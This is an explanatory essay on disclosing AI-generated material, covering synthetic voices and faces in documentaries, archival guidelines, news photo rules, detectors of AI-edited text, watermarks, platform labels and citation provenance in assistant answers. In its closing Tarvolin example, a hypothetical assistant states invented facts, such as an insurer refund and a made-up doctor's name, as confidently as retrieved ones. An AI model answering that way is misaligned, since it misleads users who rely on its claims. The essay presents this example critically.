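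People can sometimes help recreate their own voices. *Spotlight on Work of the Archival Producers Alliance* (Squire, 2026) describes an example from the documentary *On Top*. The director, Haley Watson, wanted her subject, Jaime, to read from old diaries, but Jaime had transitioned since writing them, and hormones had changed their voice. Watson used an ElevenLabs tool to recreate the earlier voice from old clips. Jaime recorded the entries in their present voice, and the tool converted the recording to the earlier voice while keeping its inflections. The delivery is therefore Jaime's own, but it reflects how they read the diaries now rather than how they would have read them then.

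Other films use synthetic material to hide people's identities. *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) follows gay and other queer people escaping persecution, and software replaced their faces with those of activists from the United States. Petrucelli told Cole that this was a good reason to use AI. Even The A.V. Club's *AI documentaries won't let the dead rest*, an October 2026 attack on AI in documentaries, distinguishes protecting people from the uses it criticizes.

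Netflix's *The Investigation of Lucy Letby* (February 2026) has a similar purpose but drew a much worse reaction. It disguises two interviewees, a mother whose baby died and a friend of Letby, the nurse convicted of murdering seven infants. Some contributors have been "digitally disguised", according to the opening notice quoted in *Lucy Letby Netflix documentary slammed for ‘AI’ interview with victim’s mum*. A label reading "digitally anonymized" also appears with the interviewees, according to PetaPixel's *These AI Avatars in a Netflix True Crime Doc Are Disturbing Viewers* (2026). Yet viewers described themselves as "weirded out" or "confused" in IBTimes UK's *Netflix's Lucy Letby Doc Sparks Outrage Over AI Usage*. Their confusion is understandable because films have for decades disguised witnesses with shadow or blur, which hide the face and leave no expression to interpret. An artificial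 face has expressions, and "digitally anonymized" doesn't tell viewers whether the grief they see on it is the mother's.

### Consent, disclosure and false evidence

People who object to these films tend to mix three complaints: that the person depicted never agreed, that the filmmakers didn't tell the audience, and that the film offers something false as evidence. A film can deserve one of these complaints but not the others.

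Disclosure does not make up for missing consent. A "synthetic voice" caption throughout Bourdain's email would have informed viewers, but it wouldn't have settled who could agree on his behalf, or whether he would have wanted strangers to hear a private message in his voice. Viewers can also be misled when the person has consented. Jaime's involvement in *On Top* is about as full as consent can be, but a viewer who didn't know about the software would still take the diary readings for old recordings.

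Disclosure can fully resolve the second complaint if it reaches the audience in time and identifies the generated element. Neville's interviews did neither for most ticket buyers. They may even have made the film harder to trust, because a viewer who knows that three lines are synthetic but can identify only one has to wonder about the rest of the narration.

Whether disclosure answers the complaint about false evidence depends on what the film uses the generated element to prove. The cloned Bourdain voice is good evidence of what he wrote, since the words are his. It is false evidence that he spoke them and weak evidence of his mood, because the filmmakers chose the tone. A caption would correct the impression that he spoke the words, but it would only partly correct the impression of his mood, since a sad voice can move people who know it is synthetic.

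The right remedy for the Pan photographs depends on which account is true. If only the backgrounds were altered, a caption such as "Background changed to protect the source" would be enough, and the pictures would still be evidence that she smiled. If software invented part of her expression, no caption could make the picture evidence of her character. The film could keep it as an illustration but would need other evidence to support the friend's description. An editor can check whether a claim depends on a synthetic element by imagining the film without that element and asking whether the claim still has support. The testimony in *Welcome to Chechnya* passes this test because it doesn't depend on what the speakers' faces look like.

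A documentary can also give a false impression without using synthetic material. The Nation's *Bourdain's Wake* connects the manufactured voice in *Roadrunner* to what its critic considers a larger fault, the film's selective use of evidence. The film leaves out the perspective of Asia Argento, with whom Bourdain had been romantically involved and whom Neville chose not to interview. Even perfect labelling of the 45 seconds of manufactured voice would not have answered that criticism.

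### The re-enactment argument

Filmmakers reply that documentaries have always been constructed. Directors stage scenes with actors, hire narrators and cut hours of interviews into minutes. The critic Jason Sheehan, who had reviewed *Roadrunner* for NPR, asked whether Neville had done anything very different from Ken Burns, who had the actor Sam Waterston read Abraham Lincoln's letters in his series on the American Civil War. Sheehan cared that the words were Bourdain's. In his view, it would have been a problem if Burns had made Lincoln praise a new Subaru. Neville has also pointed out that AI is a "big, sloppy label", and that sound mixers were using some version of it 20 years ago to bring out certain frequencies.

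This reply shows that a documentary need not contain only unprocessed recordings. It also shows that the use of AI is a poor test of what is acceptable, since a hired impressionist could have misled *Roadrunner*'s audience just as well. But the comparison with Waterston fails because nobody who hears him thinks they are hearing a recording of Lincoln, who died before the invention of the phonograph. Bourdain left thousands of hours of recordings, the film is full of them, and Neville wanted the new lines to pass for more of the same. More generally, Petrucelli says that re-creations usually come with an obvious stylistic cue.

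The Archival Producers Alliance (APA) accepts that AI material is on a continuum with older re-creations. But in PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*, its directors argue that the risk is greater because AI takes so little time and money. A production has several chances to reconsider a staged scene, which needs actors, costumes and a day's filming, but fewer to reconsider a photograph it can generate in a morning.

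Ava DuVernay's *14th*, a film about the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, revived the argument in October 2026. DuVernay used AI to animate people in archive photographs. In The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay invites you to make up your own mind about AI*, she stressed that her team had not fabricated anyone or imitated a person's voice to say something that person didn't say. Her distinction is valid but limited. The photographs still show that these people existed and what they wore. The added gestures are not evidence of anything, and the film could state this in a short caption. In her October attack for The A.V. Club, Monica Castillo makes a complaint that a caption wouldn't answer. She finds the animated dead "ghoulish" and thinks DuVernay could have hired actors or left the pictures still. She accepts re-enactment but objects to this method, more on grounds of taste and respect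 than of deception.

### The Archival Producers Alliance's procedure

The APA published a voluntary eight-page guide, *Best Practices for Use of Generative AI in Documentaries*, in September 2024. More than 30 production companies endorsed it within about a month, according to Howzell, in *Archival Producers Alliance*. Suppose a director is making a film about the closure of a rural hospital. A nurse who worked there for 30 years left a diary when she died, and her daughter agrees to let a clone of the nurse's voice read from it.

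The director should first look for primary sources. The nurse may have given a radio interview, or the film could show the handwritten page while her daughter reads it. The APA's directors accept that AI can help when archives hold little material, for instance about people left out of the historical record. They also warn that image generators learn from an incomplete record, because most physical film and sound archives have never been digitised. A generated picture of a 1950s ward may therefore look convincing but reproduce a stereotype.

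If the director still wants the voice, someone has to log it on a cue sheet, as productions already do for music. The sheet records the prompt, the software version, the date of creation, a description and the timecodes. The entry here might read "00:28:00 to 00:29:00, clone of the nurse's voice, diary for 3 March", followed by the tool and the text it was given. Howzell adds copyright details to the list. These also matter to the production, which may not be able to claim copyright in some AI material, and to its insurer.

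The crew also needs to know which material is generated. The guide recommends a temporary watermark on such material during editing, so that nobody mistakes it for archival material. Stephanie Jenkins, another of the APA's directors, told Howzell that a film can take five or ten years, with the director, editors and archival producers in different places. An image that everyone knew was a placeholder in the second year may be taken for an archival one by the sixth. According to Squire, Jenkins also recommends that AI images in pitch materials carry a note saying they can't go into the finished film.

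The weak point is that on some productions it is unclear who will track the AI elements, as Eugen Bräunig of the APA told Keogan in *Work in Progress*. He thinks archival producers are well placed to do it, but complains that films often hire them late, when the edit is already full of unsourced material. A cue sheet started that late depends on people's memories.

Finally, the guide "strongly" advises filmmakers to tell the audience. They can choose whether to use a caption or watermark, narration, or a notice at the start. The guide also recommends listing AI material in the credits, according to Desktop Documentaries' *Best Practices for Use of Generative AI in Documentaries*. Rachel Antell, the third director, told Howzell that filmmakers were never going to be keen to put "generated by AI" across their pictures. The guide therefore also suggests subtler signals like those used in re-enactments,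 such as a colour filter, a special frame or a change in aspect ratio.

### A 30-second clip

These methods look roughly equivalent to someone who watches the whole hospital film, but they differ when somebody posts 30 seconds of it online. For example, the cloned voice might read the diary for a full minute, and the clip might come from the middle of that minute.

| Disclosure in the film | What someone watching the clip would get |
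|---|---|
| Notice at the start | Nothing |
| End credits | Nothing |
| Spoken explanation before the reading | Nothing |
| Caption for the first five seconds of the reading | Nothing |
| Special frame or colour filter | The frame or filter, without its meaning |
| Caption throughout the reading | The whole disclosure, unless someone crops it out or shares only the sound |

The short caption would do badly even if people cut their clips at random. A 30-second clip from a 60-second reading can begin at any point in the first 30 seconds, and it catches part of the caption only if it begins in the first five. The chance of that is

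5 / 30 = 1/6, or about 17%.

The film would have to start a new five-second caption at least every 25 seconds to guarantee that every 30-second clip contains a complete one, so leaving the caption up would be simpler.

The Petito series has this problem. According to the Express Tribune's *Netflix doc on Gabby Petito features AI voice, prompting ethical concerns* (2025), the notice appears about 21 minutes into the first episode, while TechRadar reports that it appears at the start. Either way, a clip from the second episode would not include it. A clip of the Letby interviews would still include their label, though the label is vague.

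Credits are still useful for naming the tool, the source text and the person who gave permission, which would be too much to read in a corner of the screen. But when viewers would otherwise take a synthetic voice or image as a record, the credits should supplement a caption that stays up as long as the synthetic element does. The caption can be as short as "Synthetic voice, words from her diary." In *Roadrunner*, such a caption would have been on screen for 45 seconds.

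Because a documentary informs people, it has reason to caption AI-generated material even if the caption may spoil a film built on mood, and even though EU law allows lighter disclosure for evidently artistic works. Content Credentials can't replace the caption, because platforms often strip them from uploaded clips.

### News photographs

News agencies instead forbid the edit. In guidance from August 2023, the Associated Press (AP) barred its staff from using generative AI to add or remove any element of a photograph. It allowed AI images that are themselves the subject of a story, provided the caption identifies them as AI-generated. Under this guidance, the AP could not have supplied the hospital photograph with the van removed, even with a label disclosing the edit, although the newspaper could lawfully publish the labeled version.

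The stricter rule suits agencies because they send pictures to many publishers, who crop them and write their own captions. A label is therefore at the same risk as in the 30-second clip. AP objects to manipulation whether or not it involves AI. In March 2024 it withdrew a portrait of the Princess of Wales and her children because someone had apparently manipulated it. Den of Geek compares that decision with Netflix's handling of the Pan photographs and argues that any undisclosed manipulation, however slight, casts doubt on a picture's truth.

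"Enhancement" is now the edit most likely to pass as harmless. After the fatal shooting of Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, people ran images of the scene through AI upscalers and wrongly identified the immigration agents involved from the results. Giancarlo Fiorella of the investigative group Bellingcat blamed the tools for a significant part of the misinformation, in CP24's *Here’s how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026). An upscaler can't recover a face that the camera didn't capture, so it generates a plausible one, which may resemble someone uninvolved. The label "AI-enhanced" would make matters worse here, because "enhanced" suggests that the altered image is better evidence than the original.

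A ban on edits applies to an agency's own photographers, but many important pictures come from elsewhere. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault (2026), the New York Times received three photographs in January 2026 that appeared to show the captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and it had to judge quickly before going to print whether AI had generated any of them.

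## Checking a disclosure when no reliable record exists

A checker who can get the original can settle most questions about a mixed item by comparing it with the published version. The photograph with the van still in it shows what the picture editor removed. Drafts, interview recordings and revision histories allow the same kind of comparison for text. People outside the newsroom usually have only the published item and perhaps a disclosure they aren't sure they believe. They can look for a watermark or use a detector, a program that estimates from the item's own features whether AI was involved. Detectors are fairly good at recognising text written entirely by a model, but less dependable on work that AI only partly made.

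### Edited text and two-class detectors

Many detectors sort text into two classes, human-written and AI-generated. An article that a reporter wrote and a model tidied fits neither class. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) ran the commercial detector Pangram on texts that models had polished to four different degrees. Pangram's scores were nearly always close to 0 (human) or 1 (AI).

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) offers a reason why AI-edited text is hard to classify. The researchers measured 14 features of style in about 45,000 human-written and AI-generated texts and 273,420 AI-edited ones. Generated text differed from human text in much the same way across eight models and five kinds of writing. Its vocabulary was more varied, and its words were spread more evenly, measured as entropy. A simple classifier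 using the 14 features usually distinguished generated from human text with over 90% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 79% on texts from GPT-OSS 120B.

AI editing left different traces. Vocabulary became only slightly more varied, and entropy fell instead of rising. The clearest change was in lexical density, the share of words that carry content rather than grammar. Because these traces are not just weaker signs of AI generation, a detector trained only on generated text has learned the wrong signs for edited text. Depending on its threshold, it may miss the editing or report that AI wrote the whole text.

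### Scoring how much AI changed

Thai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mixed text, which could be called separable and entangled. The hospital feature is separable because a model wrote the summary and a reporter wrote the rest, so a checker can look for the boundary between them. According to The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy*, a later version of Pangram scores each segment of a long document separately to find such boundaries, and has four categories instead of two.

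A text is entangled if AI has reworked a person's sentences. Even if a model replaces every word in a paragraph with a synonym, the ideas and their order are still the writer's. Such a text has no boundary between human and AI writing, so the detector EditLens scores how much AI changed the text instead of looking for one.

The researchers started with reviews, stories, news and educational articles that people had written before language models became widely available in 2022. They had three models edit these texts using 303 instructions, which ranged from fixing mistakes to substantial rewriting, and measured how much each edited version differed from its original. One measure compares the overall meaning of the two versions. The other counts how many phrases in the edited version have a close match in the original. For 100 texts, three people with long exposure to AI writing judged which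 of two edited versions contained more AI editing. Their judgments agreed moderately well with both measures. The researchers then trained a language model to estimate the measured change using only the edited version, since a checker usually won't have the original.

EditLens distinguished human text from text with any AI involvement 94.0% of the time, compared with 80.7% for Pangram, the best of the older detectors in the test. It sorted texts into human, edited and generated with 90.2% accuracy. Three of the four researchers work for Pangram Labs, and most test texts were of the same kinds as the training texts, so a checker should expect somewhat worse results elsewhere.

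A score for the degree of editing is useful to a teacher who allows proofreading but forbids generated essays, because the teacher can set a threshold between the two. It is less useful for a newspaper article because, like a percentage, it doesn't show whether the changes were harmless.

### Finding the words that AI changed

A newer method, MixDetect, tries to locate the edits. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, have it make two estimates for each word: how likely it is that AI edited the word, and how large the edit was if so. Averaging these over a text gives the scope of the editing, Q, and its intensity, M. Multiplying them gives the overall amount:

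S = Q × M.

Suppose AI lightly rewords 400 words of a 1,000-word article, with an average intensity of 0.2. Then Q is 0.4 and S is 0.08. If AI instead rewrites 100 words with an intensity of 0.8, Q is 0.1 but S is still 0.08. A detector that reports only S can't distinguish the two articles, but one that also reports its estimates for individual words can.

The researchers trained the system on the EditLens texts by matching the words of each edited version to those of its original. An unchanged word counts as unedited. A substituted word gets an intensity between 0 and 1, depending on how much its meaning in context differs from that of the word it replaced. An inserted word gets 1. Once trained, the system needs only the finished text, as EditLens does.

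MixDetect also did better than earlier detectors at sorting whole texts into human, edited and generated. The table shows macro-F1, a score out of 1 that weights the three classes equally.

| Test texts | MixDetect | EditLens (smaller version) | Best of four other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training texts | 0.916 | 0.881 | 0.607 |
| Emails, a kind of text absent from training | 0.865 | 0.674 | 0.660 |
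| Texts from a model absent from training | 0.893 | 0.860 | 0.592 |

MixDetect's results for individual words are weaker. Given one edited and one unedited word at random, it ranks the edited one higher 88.5% of the time (an AUROC of 0.885), so any cut-off would still misclassify many words in a 1,000-word article. Its estimates of the size of each substitution are weaker still, with a correlation of only 0.384 between predicted and actual size.

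Encouragingly, MixDetect's average score rose when AI edited essays but not when people revised them. For 86 essays that people had revised themselves, the average was 0.011 both before and after revision. When AI edited the same essays, the average was 0.594, and the AI version scored highest in all 86 cases.

Deletions are a more serious problem. A deleted word doesn't appear in the finished text, so the training labels for MixDetect don't record it. The phrase-matching measure behind one version of EditLens doesn't count deletions either. If a model drops "not" from "the ward will not close", every remaining word counts as the reporter's own, although the sentence now means the opposite.

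### Lightly polished articles

In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) tested how detectors classify human writing that AI has only polished. They collected 400 Arabic articles published in 2020 or earlier and had ten language models polish each one at four strengths, the lightest of which was supposed to change 10% of the text. They then used detectors to classify the articles as written by a person or by AI, and counted "human" as the correct answer for all of them.

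The best commercial detector, Originality.AI, correctly identified 92% of the untouched articles as human. After the lightest polish by the models Mistral or Gemma-3, it identified only 12% as human. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best of the general language models the researchers also used as detectors, scored 83.51% on untouched articles and 57.63% on articles lightly polished by LLaMA-3.

These are the worst cases, and Originality.AI still identified 90% of the articles that Claude had lightly polished. The researchers tested the commercial detectors on only 100 of the 400 articles because they had to enter every version by hand. Gemma-3 also changed far more than it was asked to. Its lightest edits averaged a 45% word overlap with the original, although the researchers required at least 60% for a "minor" edit.

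The lightest edits by Mistral and LLaMA-4 both qualified as minor, each with an overlap of 65%, so the two models had changed about the same share of the words. Yet Originality.AI identified 71% of LLaMA-4's versions as human and only 12% of Mistral's. A writer's risk of a false accusation therefore depended heavily on which model they had used, and few writers could have known that in advance.

A detector can also avoid these errors by classifying almost everything as human-written, but that makes it useless. GPT-4o did this. Its answers barely changed after the text was lightly polished, but it also classified about 85% of the fully AI-generated articles as human-written.

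It is debatable whether "human" should be the only correct answer for an article that a person wrote and AI polished. A detector's flag is as ambiguous as the label "AI-generated", and this matters most when someone uses the result against an author.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose an editor runs 1,000 submitted texts through a detector. Of these, 600 were written without AI, 300 had their grammar corrected by AI, and 100 contain AI-generated paragraphs. The rates below are invented for illustration.

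| Texts | Number | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 600 | 1% | 6 |
| Grammar-polished | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| With generated paragraphs | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 156 |

Of the 156 flagged texts, 66 contain no generated paragraph:

(6 + 60) / 156 = 42%.

If the editor accused all 156 authors of submitting generated paragraphs, 66 of the accusations would be false, even though the detector wrongly flags only 1% of texts written without AI. That rate is realistic, since *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) found that a detector flagged between 0% and 2.2% of each month's medical articles from before generative AI became popular.

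Most of the false accusations come from polished texts, so the share of accusations that are false depends mainly on how often the detector flags those texts. If it flagged 5% of them, the share would fall to 19% (21 of 111). If it flagged 88%, as Originality.AI did with articles polished by Mistral, the share would rise to 75% (270 of 360).

The flags are much better evidence for the weaker claim that AI had some part in a text. This was true of 150 of the 156 flagged texts, or 96%, so an editor could reasonably doubt an author's declaration that no AI was used in a flagged text. But the absence of a flag wouldn't confirm such a declaration. Of the 844 unflagged texts, 240 are polished and 10 contain generated paragraphs, so AI was involved in 30% of them.

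A flag is therefore a good reason to ask for drafts and notes and to question the author about particular passages, but it isn't enough for an accusation. Bao and colleagues likewise state that MixDetect should not be the sole basis for a decision about authorship or academic misconduct. Flags can already have serious consequences. According to Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026), people have credited Pangram with helping to wreck a lucrative book deal and with exposing AI use at The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. Russell and colleagues had earlier found that opinion pieces in those two newspapers and The Washington Post were 6.4 times as likely as their news articles to contain text that Pangram classed as AI-generated.

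A detector can't establish whether a quotation is genuine or whether an AI assistant's citation supports its answer. The people quoted can settle whether they said the words, as some did in Vandermeersch's case.

### Watermarks and short insertions

A watermark is usually better evidence than a detector's estimate, because a company put it there on purpose. A model can watermark text by slightly favouring certain words in a pattern that software can later recognise. The text must be long enough for the pattern to stand out from chance. Companies that follow the European Commission's Code of Practice don't have to watermark text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, though its drafters expect the limit to fall as methods improve.

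The three-sentence summary of the hospital feature is probably well below this limit, and a 12-word quotation certainly is. Both could go unmarked even if every company followed the code. Signed metadata can cover a short summary in a PDF or on a web page, but the code doesn't require it for plain text, such as a chatbot's reply. Short passages can therefore be the hardest to mark, even when they are the parts of an article that most need checking.

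Watermarks in longer plain text are less reliable than the drafters would like, so companies may restrict the checking tools to verified experts, including fact-checkers and researchers. An ordinary reader may not be able to use these tools.

A detected watermark shows only that a particular company's model produced the wording. If a reporter had a model rewrite 500 words the reporter had written, the watermark could run through the whole passage even though the facts and the argument were the reporter's. The code allows, but doesn't require, checking tools to show what proportion of an item AI generated and where the changes are.

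Failing to find a watermark shows very little. The text may be too short or too old, or the checker may have used the wrong company's tool. Companies that signed the code have until 2 February 2027 to give checkers a way to find or query the right tool without trying every company's in turn.

### Altered regions in pictures and sound

AI edits to a picture or recording are often confined to one part of it, so in principle a checker can look for a part that doesn't match its surroundings. A camera leaves fine noise across a whole photograph, and saving it as a JPEG adds a regular pattern. A generated patch of wall may lack the noise or interrupt the pattern. In a recording, the background hum or the room's echo may change where someone has inserted a synthetic phrase.

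These differences fade when a platform compresses the file. Some generative editing tools also recreate the entire picture to change one corner, which can leave traces of AI in areas that still show what the camera recorded. The audio version of the hospital feature has no join to find because the voice is synthetic throughout.

Forensic detection, which looks for AI content without relying on a mark, is optional under the EU code because the drafters concluded that it was not yet mature enough to meet the AI Act's quality requirements.

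People who examine pictures by eye also disagree. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, an audit of social media from September 2026, three researchers examined 500 posts for signs of AI such as missing shadows, garbled lettering and lips that didn't match the speech. In the main round, two of them classified each post as fully generated or manipulated, partly so, free of such signs or unclear. They agreed 83% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The researchers found mixed posts and videos with several segments especially hard to judge against the EU's definition of a deepfake. Some deepfakes were hidden inside longer compilation videos. Five posts in which the researchers found no clear signs of AI carried a platform's AI label.

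### How often platforms apply labels

The 500 posts came from a sample of 10,722 on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The researchers classified 177 of the 500 as fully or partly generated or manipulated. They then set aside digital graphics such as infographics, which any software could have produced. Of the 141 posts left, 58% carried a platform's AI label or a visible notice in the picture.

The rate was lower for topics where a label would matter more. The researchers searched for words such as "war", "police" and "migrants" and found 43 deepfakes among the results, only 14 of which (33%) had a platform label. Deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

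The researchers recorded fully and partly generated posts separately, and counted a video as partly generated if it had even a short AI segment. But they give labelling rates only for the two groups combined, so their results don't show whether platforms fail to label partly generated posts more often than fully generated ones.

Their upload test doesn't show this either, because it used only fully generated files. They made 17 pictures and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to the four platforms wherever the format allowed, for 59 uploads in total. The platforms labelled 36 of these, or 61%, although 15 of the 17 files contained machine-readable signs of AI. Instagram labelled 14 of the 17 files and X only 7. Fully generated files are easy cases, and a video with ten synthetic seconds in the middle could well be labelled less often, since the AI tool's signal may be lost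 when someone edits the clip into a longer film.

A much larger source is the public database where the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to submit a "statement of reasons" when they restrict content. Sekwenz found about 153 million statements filed under "Synthetic Media" between September 2023 and April 2026. Roughly 130 million reported removals and 19 million reported demotions, which make a post less visible. Only about 1.42 million, or 0.9%, reported labels, but this small share may not mean that platforms rarely label such content.

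Sekwenz warns against reading this as a labelling rate. The database counts statements, not separate posts, and depends on what each platform chooses to report. A statement in this category doesn't prove that the platform acted because the content was synthetic, and the figures can't show how often platforms apply labels without reporting them. The audit supports the last point. Only two of its four platforms, Instagram and X, seemed to use the "Synthetic Media" category. Yet 21% of the TikTok posts in the full sample had an AI label, and those labels would be missing from Sekwenz's count.

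### What researchers declare

Many journals and conferences ask authors to declare their use of AI, so we can compare what authors say with what detectors find. Declaration rates vary widely between publishers. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found a declaration of AI use in the writing in 7.0% of sampled Elsevier articles from 2025, 2.2% of MDPI's, and 1.4% of those from IEEE and Wiley. It found none at the American Chemical Society or the Royal Society of Chemistry. Most of the difference is probably because Elsevier asks authors for a separate declaration on generative AI.

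Disclosure is much more common at two computer science conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR and 40% of papers at EMNLP, where authors answer a checklist.

Across journals in general, declarations are still rare. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) cites a rise from about 0.01% of articles in early 2023 to 0.43%. Declarations are also hard to count. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) searched 164,000 papers for them and had to filter out many passages about AI used in experiments rather than in the writing.

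The gap between declared and detected AI use is a poor measure of dishonesty, because a detector can miss use that authors openly disclose. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) found that only about one in eight economics working papers flagged by a detector disclosed any use of AI, but also that the detector flagged only about one in seven of the papers that did disclose it. Most authors who disclosed AI use had used it for their data or code, which leaves no trace in an introduction.

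Similarly, the medical study's detector flagged 40% of the papers that declared the use of a language model. The other 60% may have contained too little AI text to reach the detector's 10% threshold, or the detector may have missed it.

Some authors probably don't disclose AI use because they expect readers to trust them less if they do. Others may think help with grammar isn't worth declaring. *When disclosure rules are not enough* cites a *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics in which more than 90% considered AI editing and translation acceptable under at least some conditions.

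A declaration can also be too generic to check. An identical statement appeared in 95 submissions to ICLR 2026, and 95 teams are unlikely to have used AI in exactly the same way. Bao and colleagues give a more useful declaration in the MixDetect paper, where they state that they used generative AI to help with programming, translation, data cleaning, figures and the readability of the text, but not to develop hypotheses or interpret results. MixDetect itself could help check only the claims about the wording. To check the rest, a sceptical reader would have to ask for the code, data and working notes.

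## Marking what an assistant retrieved, inferred, recalled or invented

A journal's readers may wonder whether AI had any part in a paper. People who ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude a question know that a model wrote the whole reply, but not whether it retrieved, inferred, recalled or invented each statement.

Suppose someone has a prescription for Tarvolin, a fictional medicine. They ask an assistant how much to take, what 30 days' treatment will cost and what to write on an insurance claim form. The assistant searches the web, opens the manufacturer's leaflet and a pharmacy's price list, and replies in six sentences:

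> The usual adult dose of Tarvolin is two tablets a day. A box of 20 tablets costs £9. Thirty days' treatment will therefore cost £27. Taking the tablets with food makes nausea less likely. Your insurer will refund most of the cost. You can write "Tarvolin, 30 days, prescribed by Dr Helen Marsh" on the claim form.

All six sentences sound equally certain, but their support differs.

| Statement | What it rests on | Kind |
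|---|---|---|
| Two tablets a day | The leaflet | Retrieved |
| £9 for 20 tablets | The price list | Retrieved |
| £27 for 30 days | A calculation: 60 tablets, or three boxes at £9 | Inferred |
| Less nausea with food | The model's training; neither document mentions food | Recalled |
| The insurer's refund | Nothing; it is a guess | Invented |
| Dr Helen Marsh | Nothing; it is a sample name | Invented |

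The user would check each kind differently. They can look up the dose in the leaflet and redo the arithmetic. They need to find a source for the advice about food, because the assistant didn't consult one. Only the insurer can confirm the refund. Dr Helen Marsh doesn't exist, and the user needs to know that before sending the form.

The guess counts as invented only because the assistant had no evidence for it. If the assistant had read in the user's policy that the insurer usually refunds 80% of the price of prescribed medicines, the same sentence would be inferred, though still uncertain.

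### Who wrote the words and what supports them

A sentence that a model generated can still be marked "retrieved", because the label describes what supports the sentence rather than who wrote it. If a reporter reads a health authority's accounts and writes that a hospital lost 40 beds, the sentence is the reporter's and the support is in the accounts. Similarly, if a medicine's leaflet reads "Adults: 1 tablet morning and evening" and the assistant writes that adults take two tablets a day, the wording is the model's and the support is in the leaflet.

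The same sentence about the dose can also have different support in different answers. With search switched off, the model might produce it from training, and it would then be recalled, even if it matched an old copy of the leaflet word for word. The user would have no document to open and could not tell from the answer whether the manufacturer had since changed the dose.

An answer can look well sourced because it names a source, even if the assistant didn't retrieve that source. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, in which a user asks for the population of Paraguay. In the approved answer, the assistant searches the web and reports a dated estimate of about 6.97 million. In the rejected answer, it gives 6,109,644, "according to the 2022 national census", without searching. OpenAI comments that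 this knowledge is probably out of date.

### Why the words carry no trace of their source

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. When an assistant can search, software finds pages that seem relevant, cuts them into passages and gives these to the model together with the question. The technical name for this is *retrieval-augmented generation*. For each new token, the model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

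p(next token | question, passages, answer so far; weights).

The weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and anything the model recalls comes from them. The retrieved passages and the weights together determine one set of probabilities, from which the software picks the next token.

Suppose the answer so far is "The usual adult dose of Tarvolin is", and the next word is "two" with probability 0.97 if the model has the leaflet and 0.30 if it doesn't. The leaflet made "two" much more likely, but the software outputs only the word. Finding the 0.30 figure would require running the model again without the leaflet.

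The model draws on both the text it was given and its weights throughout an answer, even within a single sentence. The leaflet may have made it likely that the fourth sentence would be about taking tablets, while the claim about food came from the weights. The finished text contains no record of these influences.

### Citations

Software can ask the model to add citations as it writes. The software numbers the passages, the model puts a number after each statement, and the user sees a link. *VeriCite* (2025), a method for making citations more reliable, starts with a draft in which the model is told to cite at least one passage in every sentence. In the Tarvolin answer, that instruction would push the model to cite a passage for the sentence about nausea, which neither document supports. An assistant needs a way to mark a statement that has no source. *CiteEval* (2025), a scheme for grading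 citations, provides one by reserving the number 0 for facts that come from the model's training.

A citation number is also generated text, so it can be missing or wrong. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) compares prompting a model for citations with two methods that enforce a citation format, one during writing and one afterwards. Both methods produced more and better citations than prompting. If a citation had an invalid structure, the model got up to three more attempts. A program can use this kind of check to confirm that a number refers to a real passage, but not that the passage supports the sentence.

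Citation coverage remained incomplete even with an enforced format. Answers could open with one or two uncited sentences, and on a set of biomedical questions that each came with five documents, the answers cited only the first two documents 81.8% of the time. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that the model recalled a statement from training, because it may have used a document without citing it.

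The link should also lead to the few words that support the answer. A link to the top of a 12-page leaflet leaves the user searching for the dose, but too many highlighted passages also waste time. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of the Indian state of Assam. Two sentences in the documents each contained the answer, and an existing system, LongCite, cited both. The paper treats the second citation as redundant because a user can check the answer with one. For a dose, though, a second citation could be worth checking if it came from an independent source.

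Quotation is stricter because an ordinary text search can check it. If the assistant quotes "1 tablet morning and evening" from the leaflet, a search will show whether the leaflet contains those exact words. But quotations take up space, and a genuine one can still mislead if the line before it is "For patients over 65". Quotations also can't directly support the £27, because no document contains that figure.

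### Checking a finished draft

An assistant can also write first and look for support afterwards. *VeriCite* has a model judge separately whether each passage helps to answer the question, extract the useful evidence and then rewrite the draft with citations. But a passage can help to answer the question without supporting a particular statement. The price list, for example, is helpful to the Tarvolin user but doesn't support any claim about nausea.

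*PaperTrail* (2026), an interface for questions about scholarly articles, splits both the answer and the articles into separate claims, matches them, and shows the user where they conflict or where the answer has left something out. Most existing systems attach sources to documents, paragraphs or sentences instead. According to the paper, these coarser links can fail when an answer combines several sources.

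Other methods try to find out which sentences an answer depended on. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) tested the shortcut of retrieving the parts of a document that look most relevant and treating them as the basis for the answer. The researchers gave the same model only those parts and asked the question again. Even when the parts made up 10% of the document, the model reached the same answer less than 80% of the time. The paper also describes asking the model to list, by number, the sentences it relied on, but that list is also generated, so somebody has to check it.

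A more direct method is to delete one sentence of the document, ask the question again, and leave the sentence out if the answer stays the same. This continues until no sentence can be removed without changing the answer. It is slow, since a 400-sentence document needs at least 400 more runs of the model, but the remaining text is short and sufficient to produce the answer. The deletions must accumulate. If a program restores each sentence before testing the next, it will miss both Assam sentences, because either one is enough on its own.

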